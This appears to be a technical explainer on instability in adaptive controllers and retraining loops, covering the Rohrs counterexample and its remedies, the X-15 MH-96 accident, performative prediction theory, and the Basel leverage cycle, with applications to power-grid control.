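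Real equipment breaks these assumptions. A valve takes a moment to open, a shaft twists slightly, and a sensor smooths its readings. Engineers leave such effects out of their models because they barely matter at low speed and because, as Rohrs and colleagues argue, nobody can model all of them. A fixed controller remains stable despite these effects if its gain (the strength of its response) is low enough, but an adaptive controller sets its own gain and can raise it too far.

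The team's main example is the process 2/(s+1), which is engineers' notation for dy/dt = −y + 2u. Its output y moves toward twice the command u over a second or so. The simulated process also had the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which the controller's design ignored. This factor passes slow signals almost unchanged but delays them by about 0.13 seconds. The controller should make the output behave like a reference model, 3/(s+3), which responds three times as fast as the process. Let r be the reference input that the output should follow, and e the output minus the model's output. The controller is

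u = p·r − q·y

and its update rule, with an adaptation rate of one, is

dp/dt = −e·r

dq/dt = e·y

Without the extra factor, p = 1.5 and q = 1 would match the model exactly, and the loop would be stable for any positive feedback gain q. With the extra factor, the behaviour of a frozen controller depends on the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458q

A standard test shows that the loop is stable only if 31 × 259 exceeds 229 + 458q, so q must stay below 17.03. At that limit the loop oscillates at √259, or 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second). The process lags by half a cycle at this frequency, so each correction arrives after the error has changed sign. The simulations started from p = 1.14 and q = 0.65, with q far below the limit.

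### Growth of loop gain at a critical frequency

The update rule multiplies the error by a signal and adds up the result. Suppose the error is a·sin(ωt + φ) and the signal contains c·sin ωt. Their product averages ½ac·cos φ, so the parameter changes by about that much every second for as long as the oscillation lasts. The controller then multiplies the parameter by the signal again, and its command contains the term

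½ac²·cos φ · t · sin ωt

The size of this term grows with time, even though the error does not. Rohrs and colleagues call this part of the controller an infinite-gain operator because the ratio of its output to its input has no upper limit. They found such operators in every family of adaptive algorithms they studied, including Åström and Wittenmark's self-tuning regulator.

The growing command does no harm if it reduces the error, but at a frequency where the process lags by half a cycle, the extra command increases the error, and the larger error makes the parameters grow faster. Once the total gain around the loop exceeds one at that frequency, every signal in the loop grows without limit.

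The team produced this failure with the input r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t. The oscillation in the output and both parameters grew roughly in proportion to time, and then the system became violently unstable, all within the 20 seconds plotted. The parameters were still well inside the region where a linear analysis predicted stability, so checking their values would have given no warning. The same controller remained stable with a slightly larger input, r = 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t. The loop lags by 133 degrees at 8 radians per second, compared with 180 degrees at 16.1.

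The updates tend to move the parameters toward the values that would match the model exactly. For a pure sine wave at 8 radians per second, those values are p = 1.28 and q = 5.1, where the loop is stable. At 16.1 radians per second, they are p = 0 and q = 17.03, which is at the stability limit.

A utility can avoid this failure by keeping fast oscillations out of the reference input. A disturbance at the critical frequency causes the same failure, and the utility has much less control over disturbances.

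### Parameter drift under a persistent disturbance

A disturbance at any other frequency, or a constant one, can also destabilize the controller, by way of parameter drift. The simplest case has no reference input at all. The controller should hold the output at zero, but something adds a constant d to it. The reference model's output is also zero, so the error equals the output, and the update rule for the feedback gain becomes

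dq/dt = y²

A square is never negative, so the gain can only rise. While it rises slowly, the output stays close to d/(1 + 2q), and solving the equation gives

(1 + 2q)³ = (1 + 2q₀)³ + 6d²t

where q₀ is the starting gain. With the team's values of d = 3.0 and q₀ = 0.65, the gain passes its limit of 17.03 after about 800 seconds. In their plot, which covers 1,120 seconds, the output appears settled for a long time before it becomes unstable. According to the formula, it even improves, falling from 1.30 to 0.09 as the gain approaches the limit. An operator who watched only the output would think that the controller was learning well.

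The formula also agrees with the team's finding that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. A smaller disturbance therefore only delays the failure. In another run, the team used a disturbance of 0.1 instead of 0.5 and gave the omitted dynamics less damping. The gain drifted more slowly but didn't have to drift as far, so the system failed in about the same time.

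An earlier version of the work, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982), gives very different disturbance sizes for the same process, reference model, starting parameters and adaptation rate. All the runs in the table became unstable.

| Disturbance | 1982 version | 1985 version |
|---|---|---|
| At the critical frequency | 5.59 × 10⁻⁶ sin 16.1t, with r = 0.3 | 0.5 sin 16.1t, with r = 2.0 |
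| At a lower frequency | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ sin 5t, with r = 0.3 | 0.5 sin 8t, with r = 2.0 |
| Constant | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, with r = 0 | 3.0, with r = 0 |

The constant disturbances in the 1982 and 1985 papers differ by a factor of exactly one million, and the 1985 paper doesn't explain the change. By the inverse-square rule, the 1982 run should have taken 10¹² times as long to fail, or about 25 million years. The value printed in 1982 therefore can't be right for the system as described, and a scaling error seems the most likely explanation. The 1982 paper also reports that the controller amplified the disturbance even while the output looked settled, which is consistent with a disturbance much larger than the stated one. The 1985 paper, which doesn't make that claim, is the one to cite. It doesn't support the idea that disturbances of a few millionths destabilize this loop within minutes.

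In 1982 the team wrote that existing adaptive algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods. By 1985 it accepted them where engineers could guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller already known to be stable.

### Signals that keep the parameters in place

In a commentary published with the 1985 paper, Åström replied that infinite-gain operators did not capture the whole problem, and he emphasised the data instead. If the reference input is a constant 2.0, the output settles at 2.0 for any parameters on the line p = q + 0.5. The values p = 1.5 and q = 1 fit the data as well as p = 17.5 and q = 17, but the second pair is almost at the stability limit. Because the input lacks the persistent excitation described earlier, disturbances can push the parameters along this line indefinitely.

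A sine-wave input carries enough information to determine two parameters. Åström argued that the dynamics left out of the model then cause no trouble if the wave is slow enough and large enough to outweigh fast inputs and noise. For controllers that can't rely on such an input, he suggested schemes that he described as versions of the rule "don't fit a model to bad data." They monitor how informative the data are and, when the data are poor, either add a test signal or switch adaptation off.

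Rohrs and colleagues accepted part of this reply. They agreed that, with varied inputs, an adaptive system that would be stable under ideal conditions can tolerate some omitted dynamics and some disturbance, but warned that the tolerable amount might be extremely small. Using a test signal on a grid would also mean deliberately varying the voltage, which a utility would be reluctant to do during a disruption.

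Slowing the updates is not always enough to stabilize the loop. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) proves that the outcome depends on which frequencies dominate the signals. At frequencies where the loop lags by less than a quarter of a cycle, the average update moves the parameters the right way. At frequencies where it lags by between a quarter and three quarters of a cycle, the average update moves them the wrong way. If the frequencies with the shorter lag dominate, the system is stable below some adaptation rate. If those with the longer lag dominate strongly enough, the parameters drift away however low the rate.

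In the example by Rohrs and colleagues, the helpful frequencies lie below about 4.1 radians per second at the starting parameters. This limit rises to about 9.1 radians per second at the parameters that match the model for an input at 8 radians per second, which is consistent with the run using that input being stable.

The proof assumes that the system is already stable with its parameters fixed, because the theorem concerns slow corrections to a stable process. The signals must also be periodic, stay within limits and carry enough information to determine every parameter. In adaptive control the signals also depend on the parameters, so the guarantee applies only near a particular solution. A cascade can violate all of these conditions, since it may push a stable grid toward instability and far from where it started.

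Researchers also disagreed about filters. Rohrs and colleagues reported that filtering the output did not fix the basic problem and that filtering the error only made the system vulnerable at a lower frequency. Kokotovic and colleagues showed that filters in the update rule can help if the designer knows roughly which frequencies are harmful. Such filters reduce the weight of those frequencies but can't add information that the signals lack.

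### Dead zones, leakage and projection

Other remedies change the update rule so that the parameters can't drift without limit. A dead zone stops updates when the error is small. Leakage constantly pulls each parameter toward a preset value, such as zero. Projection keeps the parameters inside a range the designer chose beforehand. The table applies each remedy to the constant disturbance of 3.0, using the slow-drift equation above.

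| Update rule | What happens to the feedback gain |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | Passes its limit of 17 after about 800 seconds |
| Ten times slower | Passes 17 after about 8,000 seconds |
| Dead zone for errors below 0.2 | Stops at 7 |
| Leakage of 1 percent of its value per second | Settles at about 5.8 |
| Projection to values of 10 or less | Stops at 10 after about 170 seconds |

A dead zone guarantees that the parameters stop changing if disturbances alone can't produce an error above the threshold. The designer therefore needs a reliable upper bound on the disturbances and has to accept any error below the threshold. If the dead zone in this example covered only errors below 0.05, the gain would have to reach 29.5 before updates stopped, and the loop would become unstable first.

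The designer doesn't need to know the size of the disturbance to use leakage, but the leakage must be strong enough. In this example, a rate below about 0.04 percent per second would let the gain pass its limit. For bounded disturbances and sufficiently fast omitted dynamics, the usual proofs guarantee that the parameters and signals stay bounded. They don't guarantee that the error vanishes, because leakage also moves the parameters away from correct values. During a long quiet period, leakage can erase what the controller learned, and the weakened controller may then respond poorly to the next disturbance.

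Projection keeps the parameters within a chosen range, even when the data come from a broken sensor. If it had kept the earlier grid controller's estimate of a generator's influence from falling below 0.5, each command after the stuck meter recovered would have turned a shortfall into an excess 60 percent as large, and the swings would have died out. The protection depends on the range chosen. If the true influence rose to 1.8, an estimate held at 0.5 would still make the swings grow. Even when every value in the range gives a stable loop, switching rapidly between them can destabilize it, so a stability proof also has to cover the updates.

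None of these guarantees automatically extends to a neural network that controls a grid. Parameter drift is the more plausible of the two failures because it requires only a persistent error and data that do not determine the parameters. Growing loop gain, the other failure, requires frequent updates. An agent that updates every five minutes is too slow to reinforce a grid oscillation that repeats every few seconds, but one that updates every 0.1 seconds could.

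### The X-15's self-adjusting gain

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. It crossed from air dense enough for ordinary control surfaces to work into air so thin that they had almost no effect. Of the three aircraft, only the X-15-3 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller compared the aircraft's rate of rotation about each axis with the rate the pilot had requested, and moved the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. The gain determined how far the surfaces moved for a given difference.

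The MH-96 raised its gain until the loop was on the verge of oscillating. It monitored the size of a small oscillation and lowered the gain when the oscillation exceeded a preset level. The designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data, and the system adapted well to large changes in the aircraft. In simulator tests, engineers varied the aircraft's stability until it was unflyable without assistance, and pilots still rated its handling acceptable with the MH-96. In flight, the system's advantage was clearest during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest.

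However, the gain was often wrong. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's movements could look like oscillation and lower the gain. At high altitude, the gain rose to its maximum because the control surfaces had little effect. The gain should have fallen as the aircraft descended into denser air, but slack in the control linkages hid the onset of oscillation and delayed the reduction.

Another problem was that the X-15's actuators, the devices that carry out commands, could move its control surfaces at no more than 26 degrees per second. On two flights before the accident, the pitch gain was far too high and large commands saturated the electronics. Saturation hid the oscillation that the gain changer was monitoring, so the gain rose further instead of falling. The oscillation grew until the surfaces were moving at their maximum rate. Pitch and roll shared the same surfaces, and pitch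 was using all the available movement, so the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Both pilots regained control.

### Flight 3-65

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. The aircraft carried a motor-driven probe that had previously flown only at lower altitudes. According to NASA (2015), the motor was a commercial product with a high-voltage component, and nobody had tested it in thin air. At high altitude it arced and disturbed systems the aircraft needed to fly safely. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a set of slides by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

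| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The carrier aircraft releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing begins at about 90,000 feet and continues until 10:33:53 |
| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre; the aircraft banks too far and starts to drift to the right |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:33:05 | He takes manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
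| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The control surfaces begin to swing between their limits at full speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

Adams died in the accident. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

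The arcing had stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin and 44 seconds before the final oscillation, but the system did not return to its earlier condition, as happens with a learner that trained on bad readings. Here the lasting effects also included errors in the aircraft's heading and in the pilot's understanding of it, in addition to any change in the controller.

### Two accounts of the accident

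*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, presented in 2008, attributes the loss of control to the inability of the MH-96 adaptive controller to cope with a sudden change in the aircraft. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, researchers from MIT and Boeing, built a detailed flight model and recreated the controller from published descriptions. They had no recorded flight data from the crash, so they took the order of events from a history based on radio transcripts.

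The simulation represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand pitch-and-roll surface, beginning 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft slowly drifted off its heading, left its planned path near its peak altitude and entered a spin, and its adaptive gains oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. A simple automatic controller with no spin-recovery technique replaced the pilot.

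The team then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that adds corrections to a conventional controller with settings for ten points along the flight path. The adaptive controller's update rule, a gradual form of projection, pulls the parameters back if they exceed a preset size. The controller also uses the known limits of the control surfaces to calculate how much of the error those limits caused, and adapts only to the rest. The aircraft completed its flight despite the same 80 percent loss.

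Dydek and colleagues concluded that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller, but their evidence is much narrower. They designed the controller for a loss of surface effectiveness and tested it on an assumed loss of that kind. The match with the real flight shows that such a loss could have started a similar sequence of events, but doesn't establish that it did. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), a later article, describes the aim more cautiously, as understanding how events "might have led" to the crash.

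NASA's review, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), drew on more evidence, including reconstructed flight data and the team's own analysis and simulation of the MH-96. It emphasised failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, which affected both the pilot's decisions and the aircraft's motion. In the related slides, Barshi and colleagues say the arcing precipitated the accident. Adams had no reliable control while it lasted and very likely couldn't recognise the problem. He had switched his main attitude display to a rarely used mode, and the evidence suggests he later responded to it as though it were in normal mode. Ground controllers saw signs of trouble but kept telling him the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues conclude that he would very likely have recovered if the controllers had aborted the mission.

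This account doesn't support the view that adaptation caused the initial loss of control, though adaptation may have contributed. The MH-96 engaged the small steering rockets depending on its gain, which electrical noise could lower. Barshi and colleagues describe the rockets as working intermittently during the wing-rocking manoeuvre, which a falling gain might produce. They also list the design of the automatic gain control as a contributing factor, because it allowed a failure in the system to interfere with the pilot's control.

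The case against the MH-96 is stronger for the final oscillation. The controller was known to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum, and according to the slides, the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. In 1971 NASA also attributed the loss to saturation, which left the aircraft without effective control or damping after the spin. But a controller frozen at the same high gain might have oscillated too. Isolating the effect of adaptation would require simulating the dive with the gain fixed, first at its value when the dive began and then at an ordinary setting. According to the slides, the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, but that would have removed both the high gain and the adaptation, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

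NASA continued to pursue adaptive control after the accident. The Space Launch System, its Moon rocket, was designed with a conventional fixed-gain controller and an adaptive addition that raises the gain when tracking errors are large and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. Engineers tested this design on an F/A-18 jet in 2013, flying more than 100 trajectories. NASA justified the addition partly with a review of launch-vehicle failures between 1990 and 2002, which found that better guidance and control might have mitigated over 40 percent of the failures caused by other malfunctions.

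### Actuator limits, sensor faults and the update rule

The X-15 and the example by Rohrs and colleagues failed for different reasons. The X-15's MH-96 controller adjusted its gain by monitoring oscillation, not by comparing the output with a reference model, so the accident does not confirm their theory. In both cases, however, the controller raised its own gain until the loop's stability depended on physical details of the equipment, and a simulation that left out those details would have missed the failure.

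The X-15's development shows how much the equipment matters. Engineers had studied the adaptive system on computers and flown a version on another aircraft, an F-101. They found new difficulties when they connected it to a full-size working copy of the X-15's control sticks, cables, linkages and actuators. This equipment had much more slack than the F-101's. On the same simulator, the aircraft followed a small roll command closely but not a large one, because the control surfaces had reached their maximum speed.

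Limits of this kind can also distort what a grid controller learns. Suppose the voltage rises by 0.8 for each unit increase in a generator's setting. The controller orders an increase of 0.10, but the generator reaches its limit after 0.04, so the voltage rises by only 0.032. The controller divides this rise by the 0.10 it ordered and gets 0.32 instead of 0.8. If this continues, its estimate approaches 0.32 and its commands become 2.5 times as large as they should be. Once the generator is no longer at its limit, each command turns a voltage shortfall into an excess 1.5 times as large.

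The error appears only if the simulation includes both the limit and the update rule. If the policy is frozen, the generator just falls short of the command, and if the generator has no limit, the controller measures the correct influence. A better controller would divide by the 0.04 that the generator actually moved, much as the controller by Dydek and colleagues accounts for saturation. But it would need a reading of that movement, which the fault that caused the voltage problem might also have cut off. The simulation should therefore pass the command through the actuator's limits, and the result through the faulty sensor, before the update rule uses either.

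More simulations of this kind may still miss the oscillation. NASA quotes Orr as saying that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found the X-15's oscillation. The review team used describing functions, an older method that replaces a limited actuator with an approximate gain and delay that depend on the size of the oscillation. This method can identify the sizes at which an oscillation would sustain itself. Engineers can then start simulations near those sizes, with commands and faults large enough to reach the actuator's limits.

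## Retraining on data the controller helped to produce

A controller that retrains learns from records of a system it has been controlling. Forecasts can also influence the outcomes they predict, although EDF's did not during the French lockdown. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call such predictions performative and analyse what happens when engineers respond by retraining repeatedly.

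Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A loss function measures how badly a model fits each data point. Repeated retraining then follows one rule:

θ′ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ)

Each version of the model is the best fit to the data that the previous version helped to produce. A model is a stable point if it is already the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

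### A forecast that changes demand

Suppose a program forecasts a district's evening demand as θ megawatts, and a second program sets the electricity price from that forecast. Demand would be 100 megawatts if the forecast were zero. Each extra megawatt in the forecast changes real demand by ε megawatts. (Earlier, ε stood for a measurement error. Here it measures feedback.) The forecaster retrains on the demand that followed, so its next forecast is

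θ′ = 100 + εθ

If a higher forecast raises the price and customers cut back, ε is negative. It could be positive if, for example, battery owners take a high forecast as a warning of shortage and charge early. The values below are larger than they would be in most real districts, to make the pattern easy to see.

The stable point is 100/(1 − ε), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by ε. At ε = −0.8 the stable point is 55.6. A forecast of 60 raises the price enough to hold demand to 52, and the next forecast, 52, lets demand rise to 58.4. The error changes sign with each retraining and shrinks. At ε = −1.2 the stable point is 45.5, and the error also changes sign each time but grows. The table also shows results for retraining that moves the forecast only halfway toward the newest data.

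| Retrainings | ε = −0.8, full | ε = −1.2, full | ε = −1.2, half | ε = 1.2, full | ε = 1.2, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 28.0 | 44.0 | 172 | 116 |
| 2 | 58.4 | 66.4 | 45.6 | 306 | 178 |
| 3 | 53.3 | 20.3 | 45.4 | 468 | 245 |
| 4 | 57.4 | 75.6 | 45.5 | 661 | 320 |
| 5 | 54.1 | 9.3 | 45.5 | 893 | 402 |

With full retraining at ε = −1.2, the seventh new forecast would be negative. In a real district, demand would reach a physical limit before then and keep swinging between extremes.

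### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The three symbols have these meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, the furthest the distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the data to turn one distribution into the other. It is a size, so a response of −0.8 counts as 0.8.
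- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning the least it curves upward around its minimum.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, the most its slope can change when the parameters or the data change by one unit.

Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, its minimum then moves by at most εβ/γ. The condition keeps this ratio below one, so each retraining brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining takes them all to the same point.

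In the demand example with half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1, so the theorem requires the response to be less than 1 in absolute value. The theorem also limits the number of retrainings needed for convergence. At ε = −0.8, a forecast that starts 4.4 megawatts from the stable point must come within 0.1 megawatts of it in at most 19 retrainings. In the calculation, it takes 18.

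Without strong convexity, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss, where the best parameter is always at one end of its range and even very weak feedback makes retraining jump between the ends forever. Neural networks generally lack strong convexity too, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the networks that control grids. The theorem also assumes unlimited data between retrainings. The version for limited data requires ε to be less than half of γ/β, guarantees only that the model ends up near the stable point, and needs a number of readings that grows exponentially with the number of measured quantities. A controller that retrains on a dozen readings from a damaged grid has no such guarantee.

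### Overshoot and self-reinforcing feedback

Engineers often suggest slower learning as a precaution. In the demand example, a forecaster that moves only a fraction η of the way toward the newest data follows

θ′ = θ + η(100 + εθ − θ)

and multiplies its distance from the stable point by

1 − η(1 − ε)

At ε = −1.2 and η = 0.5, this factor is −0.1, so each retraining removes 90 percent of the error. At this ε, the forecast would also settle for any other positive η below 2/2.2, or about 0.91. At ε = 1.2, the factor is 1 + 0.2η, which exceeds one for every positive η, so slower learning can't make the forecast settle.

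| Feedback | Full retraining | Small η |
|---|---|---|
| ε below −1 | Error alternates and grows | Settles |
| ε between −1 and 0 | Error alternates and shrinks | Settles without alternating |
| ε between 0 and 1 | Settles from one side | Settles from one side, more slowly |
| ε above 1 | Runs away in one direction | Runs away more slowly |

When ε is negative, retraining can move the forecast in the right direction but too far, because changing the forecast also changes demand. Smaller steps reduce this risk. When ε is above 1, raising the forecast raises demand even more, so the data appear to justify raising it again.

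The theorem uses only the size of ε, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) proved that when ε is at or above γ/β, small gradient steps can fail to converge in the worst case, whatever positive step sizes are chosen. The failure occurs with a response of 1.2 but not with −1.2, so an engineer choosing a remedy needs to know the sign of the feedback as well as its strength.

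Forecast errors can reveal the sign. Overshoot produces errors that alternate between too high and too low, whereas at ε = 1.2 real demand exceeds the forecast every time. An operator who watches only the percentage error could miss a runaway. That error falls from 65 percent of demand for the first forecast in the table to 26 percent for the fifth, so the forecasts seem to be improving while demand rises far beyond what the district can supply.

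Slower learning still delays the effects of self-reinforcing feedback. With η = 0.05 and an update every five minutes, a forecast of 60 takes four hours to reach about 400, whereas with full retraining it passes that level at the third update. Four hours might be long enough for an operator to intervene.

Training on all past data gives similar protection. If the forecaster averages every demand reading since its first deployment, retraining number t moves the forecast 1/t of the way toward the newest reading. At ε = −1.2, the forecasts are then 28, 47.2 and 45.9, already close to the stable point. At ε = 1.2, they still grow without limit, but more and more slowly.

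### Stable points and good outcomes

At a stable point, the model's forecasts are accurate, but the outcome they help produce may be bad. Suppose the line to the district can carry only 50 megawatts, and ε is −0.8. Retraining settles at a forecast of 55.6 megawatts, which demand matches exactly, overloading the line. A forecast of 62.5 would raise the price enough to hold demand to 50. Retraining would replace this useful forecast because it is 12.5 megawatts above actual demand.

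Even when accuracy is the only goal, the stable model may not be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one version that fits their formulas, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 75 percent, and heads comes up 75 percent of the time. The model with the lowest loss predicts 83 percent, and heads comes up 77 percent of the time. Its prediction is slightly off, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable model and the lowest-loss model are close together when feedback is weak and the loss curves strongly. That result concerns only prediction loss, so it does not guarantee anything about the overloaded line.

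Retraining on consumption recorded during rationing can perpetuate a blackout. In the earlier example, a forecaster learned to predict 60 megawatts for a district that wanted 100. If the dispatch program then schedules exactly 60 and the utility disconnects everyone it can't supply, the meter records 60 again. The forecast matches the reading, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The same would happen with any forecast between 0 and 100.

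Supply can recover if the dispatch program includes a reserve. If it schedules 10 percent more than the forecast, the forecaster trains on deliveries of 66 megawatts, then 72.6, and so on. The self-reinforcing feedback now increases supply, which is fully restored after five retrainings. With η = 0.05, it would take 84 retrainings. Slower learning would keep customers disconnected for longer, even though every sensor works and nothing oscillates.

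Some systems have no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0. A factory that shuts down whenever the forecast price passes a threshold could behave like this. With η = 0.1 the prediction would swing only between about 0.47 and 0.53, but the factory would still switch off or on at every retraining, and the load on the grid would keep jumping.

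### Which signals retraining settles on

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, examines cases where the model's influence is strong. He assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, and calls this part the stable signal. In the demand example it is the 100 megawatts. He then adds a penalty of strength δ for large predictions, which changes the retraining rule to

θ′ = (100 + εθ)/(1 + δ)

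Unless the forecast starts at the fixed point, this converges if and only if |ε| < 1 + δ. A penalty of δ = 1 is therefore enough to stop the runaway at ε = 1.2. No choice of η could do this, because the adaptation rate changes only how fast the forecast moves, whereas the penalty changes the value it moves toward.

The penalty also biases the forecast. At ε = 1.2 and δ = 1, the forecast settles at 125 megawatts while real demand is 250, so a dispatch program that used it would schedule half the generation needed. Convergence alone is little evidence of safety, because a penalty of 0.25 would also make retraining converge, but to a forecast of 2,000 megawatts and a demand of 2,500.

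Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the direction of the stable signal, or the ranking of alternatives, but not absolute numbers. That could suit a program that ranks lines for inspection better than one that schedules megawatts. Preserving the ranking also depends on the model having the same influence everywhere. Suppose one district has an underlying demand of 100 and a response of −1.2, and another has an underlying demand of 80 and a response of 0.5. With a penalty of 1, their forecasts settle at 31 and 53. If a communications fault then cut off the price signal, the first district would have the higher demand despite its lower forecast. Hardt's analysis allows for such differences and shows that the result may then not follow the stable signal.

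He also shows how to measure the feedback from three successive versions of a model. In the example at ε = −1.2, the forecasts 60, 28 and 66.4 change by −32 and then by 38.4, a ratio of −1.2. An engineer who knew this ratio could calculate the stable point of 45.5 and set the forecast to it directly, even though retraining was moving the forecast further away.

This measurement could be misleading during a disruption. Suppose the underlying demand falls from 100 to 90 before the third version. That version then forecasts 56.4 and the ratio becomes −0.89, which would make retraining look as if it is about to settle. Hardt notes that this method needs extra assumptions when the environment changes over time. He does prove that the starting model's influence still fades in a changing system if feedback stays below the limit throughout, but the system may have no single point at which to settle.

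### A bank that learns risk from prices it moves

The demand example has one learned number and an immediate response. *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015) simulates a fuller loop, in which a bank estimates risk from recent prices and adjusts its borrowing, which moves the prices it will learn from next. The Basel rules are international standards for how much capital banks must hold against their risks.

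The bank's leverage is its total assets divided by its equity, the part of those assets that it owns free of debt. It estimates the variance of an asset's returns, σ², with a moving average that gives the newest squared return a weight of 0.05. This is the averaging rule from the earlier discussion of lag and noise, with η = 0.05. The bank then sets a target for its leverage:

target = α(σ² + σ₀²)ᵇ

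Here α sets how much risk the bank accepts, σ₀² is a small constant, and b determines how the target responds to perceived risk. At b = −0.5, the target is inversely proportional to volatility, which is how a bank behaves if it limits the loss it could suffer with a given small probability. At b = 0, the target does not depend on what the bank has learned.

In each step of the simulation, which represents about five weeks, the bank updates its risk estimate and buys or sells enough to close 95 percent of the gap to its target. The other investor, a fund that doesn't borrow, buys when the price is below a fixed fundamental value and sells when it is above, with random variations. The price then adjusts until the two investors together want to hold all of the asset. The six numbers the simulation tracks include the bank's risk estimate, so together they are a small example of a joint state.

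After a crash, perceived risk is high and the bank borrows little. As the crash recedes into the past, perceived risk falls and the bank borrows more to buy the asset, which pushes up the price. Because the price rises in small, steady steps, the asset looks even safer. Eventually leverage is so high that a slight increase in perceived risk forces a large sale. The sale lowers the price, which raises perceived risk and forces further sales until the fund's purchases stop the fall. With the model's default settings, a rise in estimated volatility from 0.005 to 0.010 cuts the bank's target leverage from 14.7 to 7.5, whereas a rise from 0.020 to 0.025 cuts it only from 3.7 to 3.0.

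Without random shocks, the model has three regimes:

- At low leverage, the price settles at its fundamental value.
- At higher leverage, the price and leverage go through irregular cycles but stay within limits.
- At still higher leverage, the price either grows without limit or falls to zero.

The bank's size determines whether its learning affects the data. When Aymanns and colleagues made the bank negligibly small, the price settled at its fundamental value, or fluctuated around it if they added shocks. With a large bank, the same rules produced cycles of about 15 years without shocks and about 10 years with them, so the cycles come from the feedback loop itself. The length of the cycles is weaker evidence, because the team chose the bank's size and appetite for risk partly to get a period of roughly ten years. The model's typical leverage of about 6 is also well below the 20 or so that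 the team reports for real banks.

Learning is only one source of the instability. Keeping leverage at a fixed target is also destabilizing. When the price rises, the bank's equity grows by a larger percentage than its assets, so its leverage falls and it borrows to buy more. Without shocks, the leverage at which the price stops settling is the same for every b, including b = 0. The bank learns from squared returns, so a tiny price movement hardly changes its estimate. Learning contributes once there are shocks. If b is between −0.5 and about −0.2, shocks make the system unstable at considerably lower leverage.

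The team also searched for the value of b that minimised the bank's average loss in its worst periods, while keeping average leverage at 5.8. Setting b = 0 amounts to freezing the policy, so the search compares learning with not learning.

| Bank's size relative to the fund | Outside shocks | Best value of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Long calm and turbulent periods | −0.5 |
| 10% | Weaker clustering | About −0.2 |
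| 27% | Weaker clustering | About 0 |

A negligible bank does best by learning, because recent volatility helps predict the near future and the bank's own trades don't affect volatility. The largest bank does best with the frozen target. The amplification ratio for the b = −0.5 rule is therefore below 1 in the top row and above 1 in the bottom row. The top row differs from the others in both its shocks and the bank's size, but between 10 and 27 percent only the size changes.

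### Speed of learning and speed of acting

The bank in this model learns slowly because it gives each new return a weight of only 0.05, but it closes 95 percent of the gap to its target in a single step. Its adaptation rate alone would therefore make it look more cautious than it is.

The model is much more stable when the bank adjusts more slowly. As Aymanns and colleagues reduced the share of the gap that the bank closed in each step, the leverage at which the price stopped settling rose sharply. If the bank never adjusted its borrowing, its estimates would not affect the market. Slowing the bank's sales but not its purchases also helped.

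The effect of slower learning is less consistent. In an earlier version of the model in *The dynamics of the leverage cycle*, Aymanns and Farmer (2014) varied the weight on the newest return from near zero to 0.5, averaging 40 runs for each setting. Lower weights, which mean slower learning, generally widened the range of risk settings at which prices stayed calm, but below about 0.04 the range shrank again. They don't fully understand why, but suspect an interaction with the time the other investor takes to rebalance. This is further evidence that slower learning is not always safer, though an unexplained result in one model is weaker evidence than the algebra of the demand example.

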